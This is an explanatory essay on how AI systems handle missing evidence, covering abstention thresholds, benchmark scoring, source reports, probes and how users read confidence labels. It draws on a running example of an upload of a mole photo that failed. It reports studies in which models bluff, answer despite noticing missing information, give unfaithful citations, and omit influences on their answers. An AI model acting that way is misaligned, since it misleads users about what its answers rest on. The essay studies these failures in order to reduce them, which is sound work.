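When the open-weight models answered directly, the largest came no closer than the smallest to counting a summary of 64 tosses as 64 tosses. The wording of the question also mattered. For the largest model, the summary counted as 9 tosses when the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when it was the probability of heads on the next one.

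The models were even less consistent about a rate they were simply given, the closest thing in the experiment to a base rate. Llama-3.1-8B stuck to the stated rate under the first wording, whatever the new tosses showed, but gave it about as much weight as 54 tosses under the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models work out the weight of the evidence behind a belief each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a count, so the form of that text affects the result. The effect of reasoning fits this account. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total, which brought the weight close to 64 for both forms of evidence. If a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong count. The three proprietary models are harder to interpret because their internals are not public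 and Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers.

The researchers inferred weight from how far the estimates moved. They did not ask the models how firmly they held those estimates, and they leave open whether a model could predict its own revisions. But if a model has no stored count, its reply to "How sure are you of that 4%?" would be another estimate, which might change with the wording and need not match how far the 4% would move given new evidence. Adding evidence and measuring how far the estimate moves is a more direct test.

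In ordinary use, the system should probably list what evidence it has before it answers, as the reasoning models did with their counts. For the mole, that might be "photos received: none; rate used: 4% of such moles". Unlike a firmness score, this tells the user what is missing and what to send. The experiment supports this idea only indirectly, since tosses are easy to count and the models had all of them in the text. If a model treated a missing photo as one it had received, its list would be wrong.

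## Declining to answer

A system that is unsure can decline to answer instead of stating low confidence. Selective prediction means answering only when a score, usually confidence, passes a threshold. Before language models existed, engineers used this idea in machines that read printed characters, so that a person could deal with the doubtful ones.

### Coverage and risk

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should be. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *d*. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should abstain when *p* is below 1 − *d*. Chow showed in 1970 that if the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors while abstaining on the same share of cases.

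Two figures describe how such a system performs:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk, as long as confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose a thousand users ask about their moles and every photo arrives. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system tells everyone "benign", so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 4%. At 0.9, it abstains on the 108 moles it flags, because it is only 67% confident that each is benign. Coverage falls to 89.2% and selective risk to 0.45%.

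The 108 moles the system declined to classify include 36 of the 40 malignant ones. Patients with these 108 moles have a one-in-three risk of cancer but learn only that the system can't tell, so abstaining is not always the cautious choice. The improvement looks large because selective risk counts only the questions the system answered, which leaves these patients out. This simple form of Chow's rule also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

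### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this grading helps explain why models still bluff after training meant to stop it. Developers optimize models for the tests, and a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

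They also reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than an abstention.

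Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering improves the expected score only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 at *t* = 0.9. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The rule is Chow's on a different scale, with the loss from abstaining equal to 1 − *t* times the loss from an error.

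Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers also state the threshold openly. Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each be best for some purposes. If testers state it, one model can be best at every threshold, by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

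### Confident defaults pass the threshold

The table applies the rule to the mole at *t* = 0.9. Its last row is for the user from a group in which 28% of moles are malignant.

| What the system receives | Confidence in "benign" | Average score for "benign" | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photo | 96% | 0.60 | Answering |
| Photo, flagged | 67% | −2.33 | Abstaining |
| Photo, not flagged | 99.55% | 0.96 | Answering |
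| Photo, not flagged, higher-risk group | 96% | 0.60 | Answering |

The system answers when it has no photo and abstains when the photo looks suspicious. The penalty does not stop the system from giving a default answer that is usually right, as with the earlier reward scheme in which abstaining did not lower the reward.

A confidence threshold above 0.96 would make the system abstain when it has no photo. But for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, the answer "you don't have it" is right 99.9% of the time without any examination, so it would pass a threshold of 0.99. A threshold also can't separate the first row from the last, because both have the same confidence.

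Whether the evidence is sufficient needs a separate test. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one, developed at Google for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The documents are sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them. If they say only that "Ali lives in Paris", they are not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They become sufficient if they add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

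The test needs no answer key, so a system can run it during ordinary use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The test does not establish that an answer is true, since a document that clearly states a wrong answer still passes.

The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. The researchers suspect that supporting text raises a model's confidence whether or not it contains the answer.

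Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the best models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes they relied on knowledge from training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and had the model abstain when the risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% in most of their tests, though one model gained nothing on one dataset.

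A combined score is suitable when the only goal is to make a system right more often, but it is less suitable for deciding when to disclose a default, because high confidence can outweigh a failed sufficiency check. A system with 96% confidence in its answer about a mole might still answer without mentioning that it has no photo. A developer would do better to keep the two results separate, using confidence to help decide whether to answer and the sufficiency check to decide whether the answer needs a label. The Google test covers only text, so it would have to be extended to check for a missing or unreadable photo, which Joren and colleagues leave to future work.

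### Noticing a gap and still answering

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not simply answer, such as those with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and finetuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

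A model that fails to abstain may not have detected that information was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two separately. They gave models questions that lacked a fact needed for a unique answer, and used another model to check whether the reasoning mentioned that the fact was missing. The models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. The lowest figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model from early 2025, so the range may not be typical of the best current models.

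The researchers then trained two open-weight models with reinforcement learning on incomplete questions.

| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after training | Noticed the gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

Even after training, the Qwen model detected the gap but answered anyway on at least 14% of the questions, and the DeepSeek model did so on at least 12%. In such cases, a model may write in its reasoning that a number is missing, then assume a value and give a definite result. The user sees only the result unless the app shows the reasoning. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the internal activity of smaller models contained more information about whether a question could be answered than their behaviour showed.

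Gu and colleagues propose a remedy called Judge-Then-Solve. Before trying to solve a problem, the model must review what it has been given and write a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must abstain. The model learns this format from examples, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting on its verdict. After this training, models that detected missing information abstained nearly every time.

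The rewards also differ from the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose in how they score a confident default. On an incomplete question, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0, even if the answer is true. If the trainers labelled the mole question without its photo as incomplete, "benign" would earn 0 even for the 96% of users whose moles are benign. On a complete question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1, which discourages the model from declining everything. But the scheme has no separate reward for saying that the photo is missing and giving the 4% base rate, so it could teach a model to withhold a useful figure.

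### Declining when memory fails

Models have improved a great deal at questions that depend on memory. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks for facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the main score as

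100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The benchmark deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which is the penalty for *t* = 0.5. When it came out in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised set of questions, dropping those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the old one, but *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

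The page also reports a hallucination rate, which does not mean the share of answers that are wrong. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often it answered them wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong and answers another 9 partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate would then be about 12/21, or 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published scores are rounded.

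The model with the best net score usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. It might still suit a user who wants as many facts as possible, but someone who cannot check answers might prefer a model that declines more often in those cases. A low rate of such wrong answers is little evidence of usefulness by itself, since the third lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

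Leaderboards have also begun to give some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives a 5% weight to hallucination rate and 10% to accuracy on the same questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. But the benchmark does not test whether a model notices that evidence is missing from a conversation, so a model that declines to guess an obscure date could still describe a photo it never received.

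### Partial evidence

Evidence that answers only part of a question can make a model more likely to guess the rest. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages about the drug. Some pages named the exact disease, some named only a broader category, and some mentioned neither. The page for lovastatin, for example, gave only the broader category, hyperlipidemia, when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell".

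| Model | Abstained, page names neither | Abstained, page names category | Answers right, page names category | Answers right, page names disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 55% | 59% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45% | 18% | 46% | 84% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75% | 43% | 53% | 91% |

The groups of questions differed in difficulty, so the researchers also compared each question with and without its page. A page that named neither the disease nor its category raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while one that named only the category raised it by 14.7. Naming the category therefore reduced abstention by 13.8 points. Wrong answers made up 7.7 of those points and right answers 6.1.

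To check that the category was responsible, Rayeed and colleagues took pages that named the disease and either replaced the name with its category or deleted the sentence. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the replacement than with the deletion. The edits showed a clear effect for all three models, including Qwen2.5 7B, which had shown almost none in the main comparison. A test with species and their broader groups gave similar results.

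These guesses are partly defaults, because the answer depends on the category given in the page, but nothing in the page affects the choice within that category. Confidence was little help in identifying them. The 7- to 14-billion-parameter models gave their wrong guesses average probabilities of 0.77 to 0.99, so a threshold that kept the right answers would also have kept most of the wrong ones. Telling the models to decline when a page named only a category raised abstention by 15 points on those pages, but also by 9 points on pages that named the disease.

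The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because it has no option for naming the category. When the researchers removed the options, no model named the exact disease from such a page, but between 17.5% and 45% of answers gave the category, which is a correct partial answer.

The mole question could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the photo fails to upload, but the user types that a clinic described the mole as a "melanocytic lesion" in a letter. The term covers both ordinary moles and melanoma, so the user could have either. But it sounds like a finding about this mole, so a model might answer more readily.

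### When something else serves the user better

"I can't tell" is honest, but it may give the user less information than the system could have. In the mole example, a labelled default is more useful because it includes the 4% figure. If a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as a visit to the doctor, a visit becomes worthwhile at a risk of 5%, and a user who isn't given a figure has to guess whether their risk is above or below that.

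A clarifying question is best when the user has the missing information and it could change the answer, as with the photo. The system can ask for the photo again and give the base rate in the same reply. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, asking about everything led to longer conversations and irrelevant questions. But one question takes little time compared with a long research report on the wrong subject, which is a reason for deep research agents to ask more often than they do.

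Partial answers suit questions that the evidence only partly settles. For the student asking about three admission rules, the system can answer the two that the documents cover and say that the third is missing. It can also give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of a made-up exact birthday, an example from Kalai and colleagues. For the drug questions, Rayeed and colleagues suggest returning a list of candidate diseases when none clearly stands out. Given the right category, a list from a medical database contained the answer 98.5% of the time, with a median of 14 candidates. Such a list might help a pharmacist but probably not a patient. Finding the right category was also much harder, and when a model chose it, the list contained the answer only 30% of the time. Current tests do little to encourage partial answers. AA-Omniscience's net score, for example, gives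 a partly correct answer zero, the same as an abstention.

Declining to answer is best when the default is too weak to act on and nobody can supply the missing evidence. In the drug study, the most accurate way to choose from the list was to ignore the drug and pick the disease with the most research papers, which was right only 47% of the time. A doctor who needs the exact disease is better off without that guess. Declining is also safer when a label marking the answer as a default is unlikely to reach the person who needs it. If a program copies the system's output into a medical record with a single field for the diagnosis, it will enter "benign" without the explanation that the photo never arrived. A blank field would be better for the next person who opens the record.

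## Whether a model can report what its answer rests on

A user can ask a model whether it used their photo to answer. The reply is a source report, meaning a model's own statement of where its answer came from. Models also give source reports without being asked, as citations or in phrases such as "based on your photo". An accurate source report would tell the user what the answer is based on, which a confidence figure or a refusal does not.

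### Available, supporting or used

The sentence "Based on your photo, the mole is benign" implies that the system had the photo, that the photo supports the answer, and that the system used it to reach the answer. The first two can be true without the third. For example, the system might ignore a clear photo of a harmless mole and answer "benign" because most moles are. A full source report has to be right about what produced the answer.

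*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) applies a similar distinction to citations. A model that knows the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the answer did not depend on the document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage after each sentence. Then they copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon,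 the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available to it.

Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. These figures measure how often matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the planted words can themselves look like weak evidence.

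### Where a source report comes from

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines where a model says its answer came from. They gave four open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. When the document gave the capital as Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo". When it was about Canada or melting snow, they answered "Paris" from memory. The researchers then asked the models to choose whether the answer had come from "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (memory).

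The experiment relied on how transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text. For each word or word fragment, a transformer computes sets of numbers called keys and values at every layer. The keys determine how strongly later words draw on that word, and the values carry the information those words draw. The model stores these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A word's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the cache for "Paris" differs between a conversation that began with a sentence about France and one that began with a sentence about snow.

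Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. This let them test three hypotheses:

1. The model rereads the document to see whether it contains the answer.
2. The model judges whether the answer fits its own knowledge.
3. The model relies on a trace that answering the question left in the cache.

| Edit made after the answer | Reports that changed, in all four models |
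|---|---|
| Delete a document that said "Tokyo", or replace it with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
| Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run with the other source | 100% |
| Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run with the same source | 0% |

Replacing the document did not change the models' reports, even though the models could quote the replacement, so rereading does not explain the reports. Copying the cache reversed every report, although it left the document, the wording of the question and answer, and the model's knowledge unchanged. The reports therefore depended on a trace of the earlier processing. The results were nearly the same with longer passages from Wikipedia.

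In the two smaller models, the researchers could also adjust the trace directly by shifting the cached values. A shift in one direction made nearly every report "context", and the opposite shift made nearly every report "knowledge". Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. Applying the shift while the models were still answering often changed the answer itself. The models had been told to use a document that said "Tokyo", but the shift made them switch to the answer from memory in 71% and 51% of cases. The trace therefore seems connected to how a model chooses a source as well as how it later describes that choice.

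These results don't show how accurate source reports are in general. The researchers used simple facts and one wording of the source question, and they kept only runs in which, before any edit, the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Most runs met this condition, but the 100% figures cover only those runs.

Afendulev and colleagues also leave open whether the trace records that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. When the document gave the capital as Paris, the expected report was "context". But the models could already name the capital, so they would have answered "Paris" without the document.

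For a missing photo, a reliable record of what was available would be enough. But models in the mirage experiments described images they had never received, and this experiment doesn't show what their traces would contain.

### Models trained to describe themselves

Models can report some influences on their decisions fairly well. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each agent's choices depended on five features, such as ceiling height, with random weights that never appeared in the training data.

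The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

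These reports describe general tendencies. A model could correctly report that it gives photos a lot of weight when judging moles and still be wrong about whether it had a photo this time.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. It got the whole prediction right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two models as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

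Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on a more varied set of behaviours. They collected unexpected responses to realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave, because plotting sine waves was its default in that language. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict which edits would change such behaviours. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other model did.

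If that result holds generally, a second system that reads the conversation could judge what an answer rested on as accurately as the model that gave it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong, which misled stronger models.

### Influences that models leave out

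A model that can describe an influence when trained to do so may still not mention it to a user. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,708 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present and at most once in the four attempts without it.

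Nine of the eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. The table shows four of the eleven and a small open-weight model before and after training. The last two columns use the likelihood ratio from the mole example to show how much each kind of report should change the odds that the suggestion was influential. A ratio of 1 means no change.

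| Model | Named it when influential | Named it when not influential | Ratio if named | Ratio if not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 6.8 | 0.36 |

A suggestion has only about a 4% chance of influencing Claude Opus 5.5's answer. When the model credits a suggestion, the odds that the suggestion mattered rise about fivefold, which brings the probability to about one in six. Most of the suggestions it credited therefore made no difference to its answer. The odds hardly change when the model does not name the suggestion.

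A model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning without telling the user. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, which then distinguished influential suggestions from others with 74% accuracy, weighting both kinds equally. Its final answers scored 50%, the same as chance. Training the final line directly, with labels from the reruns, produced the much better results in the table. The improvement carried over to some other kinds of information but barely to notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. A related method, confession training, has the model report on its conduct after it answers.

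Even an accurate "none" means only that the answer does not rest on the supplied information. Users cannot tell from it whether the answer is a remembered fact or a guess from a base rate. The researchers also warn that users may read too much into it, since the trained models still make mistakes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to models' explanations. It found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict how the first model would answer when details of the question changed. About 7% of explanations from frontier models, and 15% from two very small ones, were so misleading that every predictor was wrong. But an explanation can pass this test and still leave out what the user needs to know. For example, "Most moles like this are benign" helps predict the system's next answer but doesn't tell the user that the photo is missing.

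### When the user asks later

The structure of a conversation also affects how models report the source of information. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of human memory for six open-weight models. Each model received pairs of words in which either the user or the model itself had supplied the second word, and then had to identify which of them had supplied it.

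When asked immediately after each pair, every model recognized its own words every time. When asked after a block of pairs, the models correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's (guessing would give 50%). Without feedback, they tended to attribute words to the user, and correctly identified only 38% of their own. Telling them whether each judgement was correct brought accuracy to about 57% for both their own words and the user's, which removed the bias but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. After the delay, their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

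The task is artificial, and stronger models may do better. But the task required no insight into the network, because the conversation recorded who had supplied each word. A user is therefore better off getting a source report with the answer than asking for one many turns later.

Long conversations could cause a further problem because some apps drop or summarize old material to save space. If an app removes a document and reprocesses the rest, the new cache will not contain the trace that the document left. Afendulev and colleagues edited caches directly and did not test this case.

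### Reading reliance from internal activity

Developers could also look for signs of what an answer rests on inside the model, rather than in what it says, using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) built probes for two open-weight vision models, with 2 and 32 billion parameters. The probes had to detect when a model that had been given an image was answering as if the image were absent.

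Simple probes trained on closely matched questions were right 57% to 81% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%. Some of these figures are the best test scores from many parts of the network, so they are probably optimistic. Another kind of probe, which compared the model's activity with and without the image, reached 98% on one set of radiology questions. But it requires a second run without the image, and a developer who has done that can compare the two answers directly.

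The labels are the main weakness. The researchers removed the image and labelled the original response a mirage if the model still gave the same answer in similar words, or genuine if it now said it was unsure or could not answer. But a model can examine an image and reach the answer it would have given anyway, as happens with an unflagged photo in the mole example. The 98% figure has another problem, because the comparison probe received activity from the run without the image. It may have partly detected whether the model admitted the image was missing, which the researchers had used to assign the labels.

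*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains cleaner labels by building examples in which the model can draw on only the context or only its memory. This leaves out the harder cases in which both contain the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examined those cases using existing methods for tracing an answer to parts of its context, and found that the methods distinguished the two sources little better than chance.

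Even an accurate probe may detect information that has little effect on the answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) could tell almost without error from a model's activity whether a prompt presented a claim as authoritative or as a rumour. Changing this signal at any single layer barely affected whether the model followed the claim in that test, but changing it at several layers had a large effect in another task.

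### When the software should make the disclosure

A model's report of its sources deserves the most trust when the user can check it. A quotation from a lease is good evidence that the lease arrived if the model could not have guessed the wording. But when Afendulev and colleagues deleted a one-sentence document and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat it, the model reconstructed it from its own answer in 26% of cases. "I couldn't see the photo" is worth acting on because resending the photo takes a minute. "Based on your photo" is much weaker evidence that the photo arrived, unless someone has tested how often the model says this when no photo arrived.

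Users should not have to rely on the model to learn whether evidence was available. Ordinary software can detect a failed upload and record whether a file opened, how much of a long document fitted within the model's limit, and whether a search stopped at its maximum number of results. The software should check what reached the model rather than what the user sent, because counting a lost file as an attachment can lead the model to describe a file it never received, as in the mirage experiments.

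When a photo is essential to the question and fails to arrive, the software should notify the user directly, and also notify the model so that its answer can account for the missing photo. But the software usually can't judge whether a missing file matters. For example, someone who attaches a photo of a mole but asks only what "melanocytic" means doesn't need the photo. The model is better placed to judge this and to report which parts of its answer the missing file affects.

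Software also can't detect whether a photo that did arrive influenced the answer. The model's report is a starting point, but Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues advise checking such reports by more direct means when the stakes are high. For the mole, this could mean an ablation test with a photo of a malignant mole.

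## What a disclosure should say and how users read it

A disclosure can include four things: what evidence was missing, which default filled the gap, how far the answer depends on that default, and what would settle the question. In the mole example, the photo was missing, the system used the 4% base rate instead, the answer depends entirely on that rate, and resending the photo would remove much of the doubt.

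Telling the user what was missing corrects the belief that the system examined the mole. Stating the default rate and the group it describes gives the user a figure to act on or dispute. Explaining how much the answer depends on defaults matters most when it also draws on evidence. For example, if the user typed that the mole had doubled in size and the system took this into account, the disclosure should say so.

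Some common phrases sound like disclosures but don't tell users that an answer rests on a default. "Based on the information available" is true of every answer. If no photo arrived, "I couldn't see the photo clearly" is worse, because it implies that one did.

### Four replies about the mole

| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | "Your mole is almost certainly benign." |
| General caveat | "Your mole is almost certainly benign. I can make mistakes, so see a doctor about any health concern." |
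| Confidence figure | "Your mole is benign (96% confidence)." |
| Statement of basis | "Your photo didn't upload, so I haven't seen the mole. About 4% of such moles are malignant, and I'd give that figure however yours looked. Please send the photo again. The risk is about one in three if I flag it and under 1 in 200 if I don't." |

Suppose that all thousand users whose uploads failed would see a doctor if they thought the risk was above 5%, and that a second upload always works.

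| Reply | What the users do | Visits to a doctor | Malignant moles no doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Wait | 0 | 40 |
| General caveat, ignored | Wait | 0 | 40 |
| General caveat, obeyed | All see a doctor | 1,000 | 0 |
| Confidence figure | Wait | 0 | 40 |
| Statement of basis | Send the photo again and see a doctor if it is flagged | 108 | 4 |

The general caveat leads users to one extreme or the other because they can't tell whether it matters in their case. The confidence figure is accurate, and someone who would see a doctor at a 2% risk can act on it. Someone who would go only at 5% will wait, without learning that a photo could have changed the decision. Only the statement of basis gives users a reason to send the photo again.

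It is also by far the longest reply. When less is at stake, a few words can serve the same purpose. Reiter's airline system could display "Departing from: Palo Alto (assumed)" next to a button for changing the city.

### How people interpret confidence labels

These comparisons assume that users read each reply as intended, but confidence figures mean different things to different people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about medication. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several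 switched between meanings during the interview.

A user who assumes that a confident system has checked the evidence would take "96% confidence" as a sign that the system had examined the photo. The figure would then reinforce the false belief the disclosure is supposed to correct.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

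The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble about confidence, source icons, source icons plus a sentence suggesting high or low confidence, or nothing. People rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated it again.

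The last column of the table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, high or low confidence shown | 3.77 and 3.62 | about 0.17 |
| Perceived accuracy, right or wrong answer | 3.78 and 3.63 | 0.16 |
| Having enough information to judge the answer, sources with a sentence or speech bubble | 3.50 and 3.34 | 0.14 |
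| Trust after learning the truth, right or wrong answer | not given | 1.94 |

Before people learned whether the answers were right, they rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. The type of label accounted for less than 1% of the variation in any rating, and it had no significant effect on trust once people knew whether the answer was right.

Labels may still be useful despite this fading, because people who know the truth no longer need them. A person with a mole may not learn the truth until it is too late to act on it. The experiment can't show whether accurate labels help people decide, because the researchers attached high and low confidence labels to both right and wrong answers and measured people's opinions of a screenshot rather than what they did next.

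However, overconfident labels seem to reduce trust more once people learn the truth. Average trust then fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence label.

People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whatever the label. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence labels also had weaker effects on medical questions, but they found no significant sign of this in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

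In the experiment, the low-confidence sentence for the plant question came closest to stating the basis for an answer. It warned that few sources list the same instructions and advised checking a gardening resource. This gives users a reason to doubt the answer and a way to check it, but it doesn't identify a default or any missing evidence.

### Where to put the disclosure

If a whole answer rests on a default, the disclosure should come first, so that the user reads "Your photo didn't upload" before any reassurance. If only part of the answer does, a label beside that part is more useful. A note at the end of a travel plan that "some details are assumed" doesn't identify which ones, and it may be lost if the traveller copies one paragraph into an email.

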